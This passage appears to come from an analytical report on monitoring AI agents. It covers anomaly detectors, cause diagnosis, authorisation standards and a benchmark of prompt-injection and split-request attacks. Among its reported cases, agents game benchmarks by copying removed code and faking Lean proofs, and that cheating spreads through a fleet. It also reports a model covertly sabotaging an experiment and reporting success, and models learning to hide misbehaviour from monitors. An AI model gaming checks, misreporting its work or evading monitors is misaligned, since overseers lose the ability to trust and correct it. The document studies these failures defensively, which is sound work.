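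With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis achieved an F1 score of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are high. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 and 0.842 when it judged the runs without TraceAegis. The published figures imply about 10 false alarms in 300 good test runs (3%) for the clinic and 21 in 300 (7%) for purchasing. As in VIGIL's tests, about half of the runs were bad, and precision would be lower if bad runs were rarer.

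On the purchasing agent, the structural check was more dependable than the check on meaning. TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unseen sequence, whichever of five language models it used. Of the 150 runs with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, it caught 64 with the weakest model and 130 with the best. But on the clinic agent, with four of the five models, it caught slightly more of the runs with familiar sequences than of those with unseen ones, for example 148 against 141 with DeepSeek-V3. The levels also helped the check on meaning. Without them, DeepSeek-V3's F1 score on the clinic agent fell to 0.756, because the rules merged visits to several departments into one confused pattern.

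The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that looks for security flaws in code. The company's testers planted instructions in a configuration file, and these instructions made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. Nothing in the file was overtly malicious. TraceAegis flagged 132 of the 140 runs (94.3%) in which the sequence of steps had been disturbed.

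These agents all have narrow jobs, so a person could have written the rule "read the symptoms before choosing a department". TraceAegis saves that labour and produces something close to a specification, which a person can read and correct. Security researchers have combined learning with specifications before, as Sekar and colleagues did for network traffic in 2002. The structural check would be much weaker for a general assistant. If users ask for all sorts of things, nearly every tool will at some point come before nearly every other, so TraceAegis would put the tools on one level and accept them in any order.

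### TrajAD and constructed anomalies

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also describe *TrajAD* as anomaly detection, but their detector learns from bad runs as well as good ones. Real bad runs with reliable labels are hard to find, so they made their own. They took successful runs from an existing collection, covering mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks, and introduced an error into one step of each. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as though the error had happened.

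There are three kinds of error. In a task failure, the agent reasons badly or makes a wrong call. In an inefficient run, it reaches the goal after pointless loops or detours. In an "unwarranted continuation", it keeps going when the task is impossible or already finished. Because the researchers chose which step to spoil, they knew where each error began without labeling it by hand. They paired 31,742 spoiled runs with their originals and used most of the pairs to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to give a verdict and identify the first bad step.

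The trained model detected 82.5% of the anomalies with a precision of 82.9%, averaged over the good and bad classes, and had an F1 score of 81.8%, up from 70.4% before training. Training improved error location more. TrajAD found the right step and described the error acceptably in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. Once the faulty step is located, the agent can return to the step before it and try again.

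TrajAD is closer to ordinary classification than to Forrest's method, because it learns a boundary between good runs and the particular errors its designers constructed. Forrest's group built their profile from normal runs only, and counted anything too unlike them against a program. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) describes an earlier approach like TrajAD's in security, training on both normal and intrusion traces of sendmail.

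A classifier may recognise errors like those in its training data even when they occur in new kinds of task. When TrajAD left simulated physical tasks out of the training data, the F1 score on those tasks was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when they were included. But the new tasks contained the same three kinds of error, so the experiment doesn't test whether anomaly detection can keep its main promise of catching misbehaviour of a kind nobody anticipated. None of the constructed errors was an attack, either. An invoice agent that efficiently sends the supplier file to a thief and stops when it has finished may resemble TrajAD's good runs more than its bad ones.

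### Hodoscope and differences between groups

Hodoscope relies least on a list of what might go wrong. It compares groups of runs, such as several models on the same benchmark, and shows a human reviewer what one group does unusually often, without classifying any action as bad.

The tool first splits the runs into actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent purpose, and leaves out project-specific names. Two searches for a function, each in a different program, should therefore get nearly the same summary. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, and the tool uses these lists to place every action on a flat map.

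Hodoscope then estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. With K groups, the difference for group g at point p is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(p)

where f_g is the density of group g and the sum runs over all the other groups h. The map shows positive values in red. A reviewer can click on points in a red region and read the original actions, or work through a ranked list. The ranking favours actions from red regions but also keeps its choices far apart, so the reviewer doesn't see the same behaviour over and over.

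On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its designers have removed from a project, one red region belonged to the model MiniMax-M2.5 and contained searches through the project's history. The designers had left the original code there, and the model was finding and copying it. Zhong and colleagues told the maintainers about this previously unreported flaw, and the maintainers removed the history. MiniMax-M2.5's score then fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 points. The maintainers didn't need to know whether the models meant to cheat, since removing the history was the right repair in either case.

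The researchers also used Hodoscope to rediscover two known problems. In one, a coding model ran `git log` in only 79 of its 4,006 actions, but these still formed a visible cluster. In the other, GPT-5 worked on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can be passed only by cheating, and the map separated several ways of cheating, such as editing the tests and adding special cases to the code. A reviewer following the ranked list would reach a confirmed problem after about 1, 3 or 4 actions, depending on the dataset, compared with about 6, 29 or 91 in random order.

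Once people know about a trick, they can tell a supervised monitor to look for it. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope to the instructions of four language models that were judging runs on ImpossibleBench. Two weaker models improved, but the detection rate of a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 86% to 58% at a false alarm rate of 5%, perhaps because the examples drew its attention away from other forms of cheating.

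Hodoscope is better suited to auditing many runs than to stopping one. A single theft of the supplier file might not form a cluster, and the file would be gone before anyone drew the map. An unusual cluster may also be harmless, because models have different ways of debugging the same program. The tool reduces how much a person has to read, but that person must still decide what is acceptable.

### Google's commercial version

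In September 2026, Google was offering a private preview of Agent Anomaly Detection, a service for agents that companies run on its cloud. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second examines those sessions and gives a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third inspects individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters.

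*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up warehouse stock. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. It could be a stocktake or an attempt to copy the catalogue for a competitor.

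Only the statistical layer is anomaly detection in the narrow sense. The service also has detectors for named threats, most of them from a list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. These threats include misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, failures that spread from agent to agent, and "rogue agents" that abandon their assigned role. Google Cloud says the service also detects "suspicious intent", which is a claim about why an agent acted. According to Pogorelec, Google is also working on letting customers write their own rules and test them on past traffic. The product therefore combines parts of all three positions on monitoring.

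The layers save compute because the heavier analysis runs only on sessions that the lighter models have flagged. But a theft that looks statistically ordinary never reaches the layer that might have detected it. The service reads logs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't block an action.

Google's overview gives no detection or false alarm rates, but the company has released a result for one later addition, a detector for sessions that run up costs by generating useless text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reports that in a test on simulated reviews of legal documents, the detector raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no added false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. Its checks run about two minutes behind the conversation,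 so it can limit costs but is too slow to stop an agent from sending an email.

### Bad histories and changing agents

A profile is only as good as the runs it is learned from. TraceAegis learns from runs its designers assume are normal, and it never removes a relation between tools once it has learned it, so one bad run can do lasting damage. Suppose that in one run from the clinic's history, the agent consulted orthopaedics before reading the symptoms. Under the published algorithm, the keyword tool, the triage tool and orthopaedics would all move to the top level. TraceAegis would then accept those three tools in any order, including the order it should flag.

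Ignoring rare events would help, and TraceAegis does so in part. It instructs its language model to keep conditions that appear in most runs and drop the outliers when merging the rules about meaning. But legitimate work can be rare too. An agent may prepare accounts only once a year, and a profile that discards unusual runs will raise an alarm every time. A person can inspect the history before training, though this brings back some of the labour the method was supposed to save. An attacker may also corrupt a profile on purpose, as Axelsson warned.

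Even a clean profile goes out of date. A Unix program behaves much the same until someone installs a new version, but a company can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon, and its supplier can replace the model. Fngi (2026), in *Day 22｜行為異常告警*, a practitioner's guide to monitoring agents, recommends comparing an agent with its own last 7 or 14 days on measures such as which tools it chooses, how many steps it takes, how its responses end and how often people have to intervene. A new prompt, a new model or a change in what users ask for can shift these figures without anything being wrong, so Fngi suggests putting such alerts in a daily summary instead of waking an engineer at night.

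A moving baseline adapts to misbehaviour as readily as to legitimate change. If one Monday the invoice agent starts attaching the supplier file to every summary, a 7-day baseline will contain only such runs by the following Monday. A longer window delays this but also prolongs the false alarms after a harmless update. Sommer and Paxson raised related doubts in 2010, arguing that learned detectors seldom moved from research into everyday use.

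Operators usually know when they have changed a prompt or a model, so they can keep the old runs as a fixed comparison group and look at what the new version does differently. Hodoscope makes this kind of comparison between models on a benchmark. Reviewers can then focus on the differences, but they still have to judge whether each one is an improvement, and they have to do this after every significant change.

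### Bad habits that spread through a fleet

Comparing an agent with its peers works only while most of them behave well. Agents that share a model may share its faults, and agents that can see one another's work may pick up new ones. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, making an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

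When several agents cheat, it is hard to tell whether they imitated each other or already tended to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem about agents that exchanged exploits on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the other agents influenced them.

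A monitor that learns what is normal can come to accept cheating as it becomes common, however it spreads. Suppose agents use a new cheat in 2% of a fleet's runs at first and in 40% a month later. A detector that treats any behaviour found in more than 5% of runs as normal would flag the cheating at first but accept it by the end of the month.

Hodoscope could still find the habit by comparing affected agents with unaffected ones, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that its signal weakens when every group misbehaves equally often. A fixed baseline from before the first cheat would keep working, at least until the next update made it obsolete. Anomaly detection is therefore most likely to work early on, when only one agent has found the trick.

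A written rule doesn't weaken as more agents break it, but someone has to write the right rule first. The system that checked the Lean proofs had a filter that blocked four commands, but not the command for redefining symbols.

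## The case for diagnosing the cause

A rule or a learned baseline can alert the manufacturer that its agent is about to email the supplier file to a firm that shouldn't have it. The manufacturer should stop the email whatever the cause. But what it should then do about the employee, the invoice, the software and the model depends on why the agent tried to send it. Advocates of diagnosis can accept that nobody needs to know the cause to block an action, because their case is about what to do afterwards.

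Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons a coding agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness (taking initiative beyond what the user would approve), an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model. It describes a classifier that checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks dangerous ones "regardless of which threat produced the action". The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it doesn't see planted text or the agent's reasoning. In tests it stopped 94.3% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 83% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

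When its classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer route. It turns to a human only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This suits an agent that was trying to help and went too far, but it also gives more attempts to an agent that is following an attacker's instructions or an aim of its own, and that agent learns from each refusal about what the classifier will allow. An operator who knew the cause could end the hijacked run at once and let the overeager one continue.

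### What each cause calls for

In the invoice example, the manufacturer would need to respond differently to each cause.

| Cause | What needs to change | Who else may be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The employee's account and access to files | Other firms the fraudsters deal with |
| Jailbreak | The model's refusals, which its developer must repair | Anyone whose model gives in to the same wording |
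| Prompt injection | The invoice with the planted text, and how the agent treats documents | Everyone else who received that invoice |
| Mistake | The address lookup, or the agent's instructions | Other users of the same tool |
| Misalignment | The permissions of every running copy, until tests show how far the problem extends | Everyone who uses the model |

The wrong response can leave the danger in place. If the manufacturer suspends the employee when the invoice was to blame, it punishes a victim and leaves the planted text in the folder, where a colleague's agent can read it. The thief keeps the account if the employee was to blame and the manufacturer deletes the invoice instead. A better address lookup helps an agent that confuses two similar addresses, but does little about an agent that knows the rule and looks for a way round it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes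 and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between a model that fails to notice a harm and one that notices and proceeds, which need different safeguards.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, collect real cases that needed different remedies. EchoLeak was a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the defences had to address what the assistant read. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, the company suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone had changed its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, so filtering the documents Grok received would not have helped.

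However, diagnosis is less tidy than the table implies. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. In the case of the injected invoice, a filter may also have missed the planted text, and a manager may have given the agent access to bank details it didn't need. Microsoft warns in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. The manufacturer may therefore need to act on several rows at once, but it still needs to know which ones.

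### One model, many copies

Misalignment has the widest consequences because a thousand other firms may be running the same model. The argument for doubting all of the copies after one confirmed case has three premises:

1. The copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.
2. The weights produced the behaviour, rather than something peculiar to this run.
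3. Other copies work in conditions similar enough to bring the behaviour out.

If all three are true, other copies will sometimes send out confidential files too, including at firms where nobody has done anything wrong. In a case of misuse, the second premise is false, because the employee's wish to steal isn't in the weights. A confirmed theft is evidence about that employee, and closing one account may be enough to solve the problem.

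The first premise is true of copies of the same version until a firm trains its copy further. But the concern may extend beyond exact copies. The Gradient Institute notes that models built with similar data and techniques tend to share blind spots and failure patterns. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that several other models would also make the kind of attack Mythos 5 had made.

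Because copies of a model share weights, wording that talks one copy out of a refusal will probably work on the others, and so will a well-made injection. A single jailbreak is therefore evidence about every copy too, which makes the contrast with misalignment less sharp. Misalignment may still cause the next failure without an attacker, whereas a jailbreak or an injection needs someone to supply the words, and an operator can block that person or text while the developer repairs the model.

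The second premise is often the hardest to establish. An agent published an article attacking a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib after he rejected its contribution. Lynch and colleagues present this as a real-world warning sign of agentic misalignment. Zenity Labs suspects that the agent's owner had given it a bold personality and that it was acting out that role. Everyone who uses the model has reason to worry if the model's own tendencies produced the article, but if the personality did, the warning applies mainly to people who write similar instructions.

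Researchers can separate these possibilities by running the same model many times. In a simulated AI laboratory, Lynch and colleagues gave models a research job that included an experiment the agent had earlier objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's key input with zeros and reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly in a combined 200 runs. Every model faced the same scenario, so the difference must come largely from the models themselves, which supports the second premise.

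It doesn't establish the third, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour and had refined this one partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate of 19 out of 20 applies to that scenario and may be far from the rate in ordinary work. A single transcript can also mislead in the other direction. In another of their scenarios, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from investors a payment to himself, but in a neighbouring run it refused to send them the misleading notice.

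How much one case should worry an operator also depends on how many clean runs surround it. Suppose the operator thinks the model has either a broad fault, which makes it break a rule in 1 run out of 100, or a narrow one, which does so in 1 run out of 10,000. At first the operator gives the broad fault a probability of only 1%. Then a violation occurs within the first 100 runs. The chance of at least one violation by then is about 63% with the broad fault and 1% with the narrow one, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the broad fault becomes

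(0.01 × 0.63) / (0.01 × 0.63 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 39%

One incident has turned a remote possibility into a serious one. But if it is the only violation in 10,000 runs, the broad fault can almost be ruled out, since it would have produced about 100. This calculation applies only to violations that the operator has attributed to the model. If the first violation was an employee's theft, it is not evidence for or against either fault.

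Anthropic's 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 reasons from clean runs in a similar way. It distinguishes coherent misaligned goals, which a model pursues consistently across many kinds of ordinary work, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in a narrow set of situations. Anthropic argues that people had used its earlier models so widely that coherent misaligned goals would probably have produced warning signs. It calls its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker, because that case depends more on which situations Anthropic tests.

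The argument from shared weights is therefore strongest for coherent goals and weakest for behaviour that one unusual prompt sets off. If the invoice agent misbehaves only under an unusual instruction that the manufacturer wrote, the other thousand firms learn little about their own risk. But a model with a coherent goal might behave well for months to avoid discovery, and its clean runs would then be no evidence that it was safe. Anthropic thinks current models are very unlikely to reach that point without earlier failures exposing them.

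### Blame, statistics and retraining

If a supplier loses money because someone used the leaked file to impersonate it, it will want to know whether to seek compensation from the employee, the manufacturer, the company that sold the agent or the developer of the model. Liability commonly depends on what people intended and what they could have prevented, and an alarm that records only an unauthorised email doesn't show either. Regulators also ask for more than such a record. Ezell and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice commits signatories to describing the chain of events and analysing the root cause.

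Counting incidents without their causes can also hide trends. If the manufacturer's alarms double in a month, a criminal group may have discovered its invoices, or a model update may have made the agent careless, but the total is the same in both cases. According to TechTarget, the research firm Gartner warns that organisations have no shared definition of an AI incident, and that the label covers drifting models, prompt injections and agents that exceed their design. Microsoft argues that if a classification has no place for a new kind of harm, responders will file it under "other" and lose the information.

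Public databases don't fill this gap. Ezell and colleagues found that these databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include an agent's logs or reasoning. They cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A coarse classification could record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, although an engineer would have to fix a different problem in each case.

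Retraining a model to avoid whatever it did in flagged traces carries a less obvious risk, because each cause calls for a different lesson. The model should learn from the injected run to ignore instructions in documents, from the fraud to question certain requests from users, and from the mistake to check addresses. If the developer penalises only the final email in all three, the model may learn to avoid sending attachments, including the ones its users need.

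When the cause is misalignment, teaching the model the wrong lesson could make later monitoring harder. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to hide its misbehaviour after researchers strongly penalised it for reasoning about cheating. A developer who trains on flagged traces without separating the causes could produce the same result by accident. Records of bad behaviour do end up in training. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says the company disclosed that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

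### Detect first, diagnose afterwards

Supporters of monitoring without diagnosis may reply that the diagnosis can wait until after the alarm. A monitor can flag the behaviour, the operator can stop it, and investigators can then look for the cause in only the flagged runs. Microsoft recommends "containment before investigation", with the investigation starting while containment is still under way. Its responders try to reduce active harm within the first hour and extend the protections to related cases over the next 24 hours. Fixes at the source, such as changes to the model, take longer.

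This order also saves a lot of work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months and sent about 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts to human reviewers. That is fewer than one run in 10,000. Many of those alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests, and reviewers had to establish this before deciding whether anything needed repair. When a diagnosis points to the model, investigators can then check its other copies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched a vast store of past runs for similar cases after its own incidents in 2026.

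The reply is persuasive about the alarm, but it still leaves an organisation needing some diagnosis. Somebody has to keep the evidence and be able to investigate. The classifier in Claude Code can ignore tool results and reasoning, but an investigator who wants to know whether an invoice contained planted text needs the invoice. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing under its agreements with some customers. Even a full record may not reveal the cause.

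It also concedes that the operator must act for a while without knowing the cause. If the model is misaligned, its other copies keep working during the investigation. Pausing them all after each alarm would make the agents useless, but pausing none would ignore the argument that copies with the same weights may share the fault. The operator therefore needs at least a rough early judgement of whether the model itself might be responsible, perhaps within the hour that Microsoft allows for containment.

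The most serious drawback of diagnosing only flagged actions is that the operator loses the chance to find a misaligned model before it acts. Suppose the invoice agent reasons about how it might send out the supplier file, finds that the company's rule would block it, and writes an ordinary summary. A monitor of actions has nothing to flag, so nobody investigates, yet that reasoning could be the earliest evidence of a fault in every copy of the agent. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its account of auto mode, and regards blocking actions and monitoring a model's reasoning as complementary.

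## Whether one standard of behaviour can cover every cause

A monitor that ignores causes still needs a definition of bad behaviour. It could check whether the agent's actions follow the user's request, stay within what the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) allows, or harm other people. These three standards usually give the same result, but where they differ, the choice of standard determines which causes the monitor covers.

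### Three standards for one email

Google's Chrome browser applies the first standard to its browsing agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text planted in the page can't influence it directly.

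In the invoice example, the employee asked for a summary, and emailing the supplier file out doesn't serve that goal. A critic of this kind could veto the email whether the cause was planted text, a misaligned model or a mix-up over addresses. But like Sapien's policies, it would let through the dishonest employee's email, and also a jailbreak, because in both cases the user asked for the action.

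A monitor that checks for harm to others would catch the fraud but miss harmless disobedience. Suppose the bookkeeping firm works for the manufacturer and is allowed to have the file. The employee asks only for a summary, but the agent also sends the file to the firm. This harms nobody, so the monitor would not flag it, even though an agent that sends files without being asked may later send one to someone who should not have it.

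People also disagree about how serious a harm is. Annotators for *When Actions Go Off-Task* judged whether each step a computer-use agent took was aligned with its task. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and their disagreements were mainly about the severity of harm.

The operator's rules can cover all five causes, as the list of approved recipients did, but they allow an email that nobody requested if it goes to a firm on the list. They also depend on the operator's honesty, since a manufacturer that wants to defraud its suppliers can approve any recipient. The table shows what a perfect monitor for each standard would do.

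| What happened | What the user asked | What the operator allows | What harms others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee steals the list, with or without a jailbreak | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Planted text, a misaligned model or a mistake sends the list to a firm that shouldn't have it | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| The agent sends the list, unasked, to a firm that may have it | Flags | Passes | Passes |
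| The manufacturer uses the agent to defraud its suppliers | Passes | Passes | Flags |

None of the three tests catches every case in the table. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever an action fails any of them, but it would then stop some legitimate work. It sometimes has to allow an action that would otherwise look harmful because the user requested it. Deleting a year of records, for example, is routine if the user asked for it but destructive if the agent did it on its own initiative. Anthropic tried a version of its Claude Code classifier that saw only the agent's tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

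### How deployed monitors combine the standards

The version that Anthropic released also reads the user's messages and interprets them narrowly. An action has to be something the user authorised, not just something related to the user's goal. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier is meant to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

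In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions that the classifier should refuse even when the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Organisations can add their own. A hard deny on the supplier file would stop both the dishonest employee and the planted text, although an employee who can switch off auto mode could bypass it.

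OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer for actions that would take it outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say the reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact together. It approves some risky actions if the user explicitly requested them. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, a user can overrule a refusal for one retry, but the reviewer may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

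On synthetic test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The injection figure covers running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data, and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, mainly because the reviewer rated the extra cases it allowed as too minor to block. One reviewer therefore did well on two causes without having to identify which one was behind an action.

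### Authorisation and cause

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank transfer to distinguish whether somebody authorised an action from what caused it. A user tells an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. If someone has planted text in the tool's output, it could redirect the money to Mallory. The output shapes the transfer in both cases, but the user chose only Alice as a recipient.

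Some guardrails against prompt injection measure this kind of influence. They remove the user's request and each piece of outside text, one at a time, to estimate how much each supports the agent's proposed action. Greater dependence on outside text is a stronger sign of an attack.

Ahad and colleagues tested a reconstruction of one such signal on 24 matched cases. In each case they kept the authorised action and its effect the same, but moved one necessary detail, such as the account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. This made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, moving the detail changed the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one. A threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions missed most of the unauthorised ones.

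The researchers constructed these cases and supplied the unauthorised actions themselves instead of waiting for an agent to produce them. The signal still rated unauthorised actions as more attack-like overall, so it has some value as evidence. But it is a poor substitute for knowing what the user permitted, because agents often need outside information to do what they were told. An employee who asks the invoice agent to email the accountants may expect it to find their address in old correspondence.

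*AIRGuard* (2026), which describes a guard that checks tool calls before they run, turns this distinction into a rule. Any material may inform the agent, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action with outside effects.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, express authorisation as a relation. Let A be the authority the user granted and auth(a) the authority that action a uses. The action goes too far when

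auth(a) ⊄ A

Suppose the invoice agent searches every employee's files when it needs only one folder. It does what the user asked and may harm nobody, but it exceeds its authority. The tool call shows what the agent searched but not what it was allowed to search, so the monitor has to get A from another source. Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody has settled how to specify A for open-ended tasks.

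Their full standard also requires that the action accomplish what the user intended and that no adversary control the agent. The second condition makes the cause of the behaviour relevant again. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) also makes cause relevant, by proposing that a monitor establish four things at every step: who issued the command, whether the overall task is authorised, whether the action serves that task, and whether information stays within its permitted bounds.

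A monitor often needs to check only whether someone entitled to request an action did so. If nobody did, it can block the action without finding out who or what prompted it. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells an agent to post a project's secret settings to a web address. The classifier monitoring the agent never sees the file, but it can still block the post because the user didn't ask for it. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a computing job's ID number, or invented it.

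Information about what the user authorised can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so the second agent's task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore uses a classifier to check the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said.

Supplying more of this context improves detection. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic misbehaviour, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Sending code to a repository can be routine or a leak depending on who can read it, whatever the agent's reason.

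### A benchmark with two kinds of attacker

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, published the most direct test of whether one monitor can cover different causes. Their benchmark of about 6,200 traces covers prompt injection and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits up a harmful request:

- 1,165 traces of split-up requests, of which 582 are harmful and the rest are benign counterparts
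- 582 versions of the harmful traces with unrelated benign requests mixed in
- 1,644 "refusal twins", which copy a harmful trace up to some point and then have the agent refuse
- 2,828 traces that contain planted instructions, which the agent obeys in 1,881 and ignores in 947

The researchers took the split-up requests and the beginnings of the injection runs from existing datasets. Gemma 4, a language model, wrote the rest, including the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls.

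They also labelled when each harmful trace becomes harmful. In one example, a user has the agent run a phishing scheme to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. The agent drafts the email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords and logs in to the company's systems. At message 67 it commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker, and the tool call at message 68 sends the data.

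The "harm window" runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful, E, to the tool call that completes the goal, O_exec:

W = [E, O_exec]

In the example, W covers messages 25 to 68. Let t\* be the first message whose suspicion score from a monitor M reaches the threshold θ. The aim is to choose M and θ so as to

maximise P(t\* ∈ W | harmful trace), subject to P(any flag | benign trace) ≤ α

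Pramod and colleagues accepted a false alarm rate of at most 10%. A flag before the window gets no credit because it interrupts an agent that has not yet committed to any harm. The median window is 10 messages long for split-up requests and 2 for injections.

They report a second measure, AUC, which is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A trace's score is the highest it receives at any point, so AUC does not depend on when the monitor gave that score.

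The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 of them general language models with different instructions and three of them ready-made safety classifiers. These are results for four of the configurations, with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor reads and rates | AUC, split-up requests | AUC, injection | First flag in window, split-up requests | First flag in window, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
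| The agent's latest message; rates the action in it | 0.904 | 0.921 | 33.4% | 62.4% |
| The whole conversation; rates the overall intention of the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 | 16.6% | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation; rates the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 | 43.3% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotes from the conversation; rates those quotes | 0.953 | 0.990 | 49.5% | 90.0% |

The second monitor looks for malice in the conversation. This works when the user is the attacker, but it is little better than guessing on injections, because the benign traces also contain planted instructions and the monitor reacts to them even though the agent ignored them. It gave 63% of these benign traces the highest possible score, so no threshold could bring its false alarms down to an acceptable level. The third monitor can read the same conversation, but it judges what the agent did about the instructions,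 and it almost perfectly separates the traces where the agent followed them from those where it ignored them.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed another monitor's instructions so that it read and judged the agent's actions. Its AUC on injection rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4, and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6. The ready-made classifiers also did worse on injection than on split-up requests. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.803 on injection and 0.913 on split-up requests, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.634 and 0.897. These classifiers check for listed categories of harmful content, none of which describes an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave.

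The two attacks break different standards. The phisher asked for every step, so a monitor that only checked whether the agent did what the user wanted would pass the whole trace. In the injection traces, the action is wrong because the user didn't ask for it. Yet both attacks could be monitored with the same instruction, which was to rate how malicious the agent's latest action is in light of the conversation. This is good evidence that one standard can cover a dishonest user and a dishonest outsider, if the monitor can see the context.

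### Early flags and refusals

Every configuration was poor at timing its flags on split-up requests. The best put its first flag inside the window in only about half of the harmful traces, and that figure is inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on the same traces used for the test. With thresholds fixed in advance, the figure for Gemma's monitors fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

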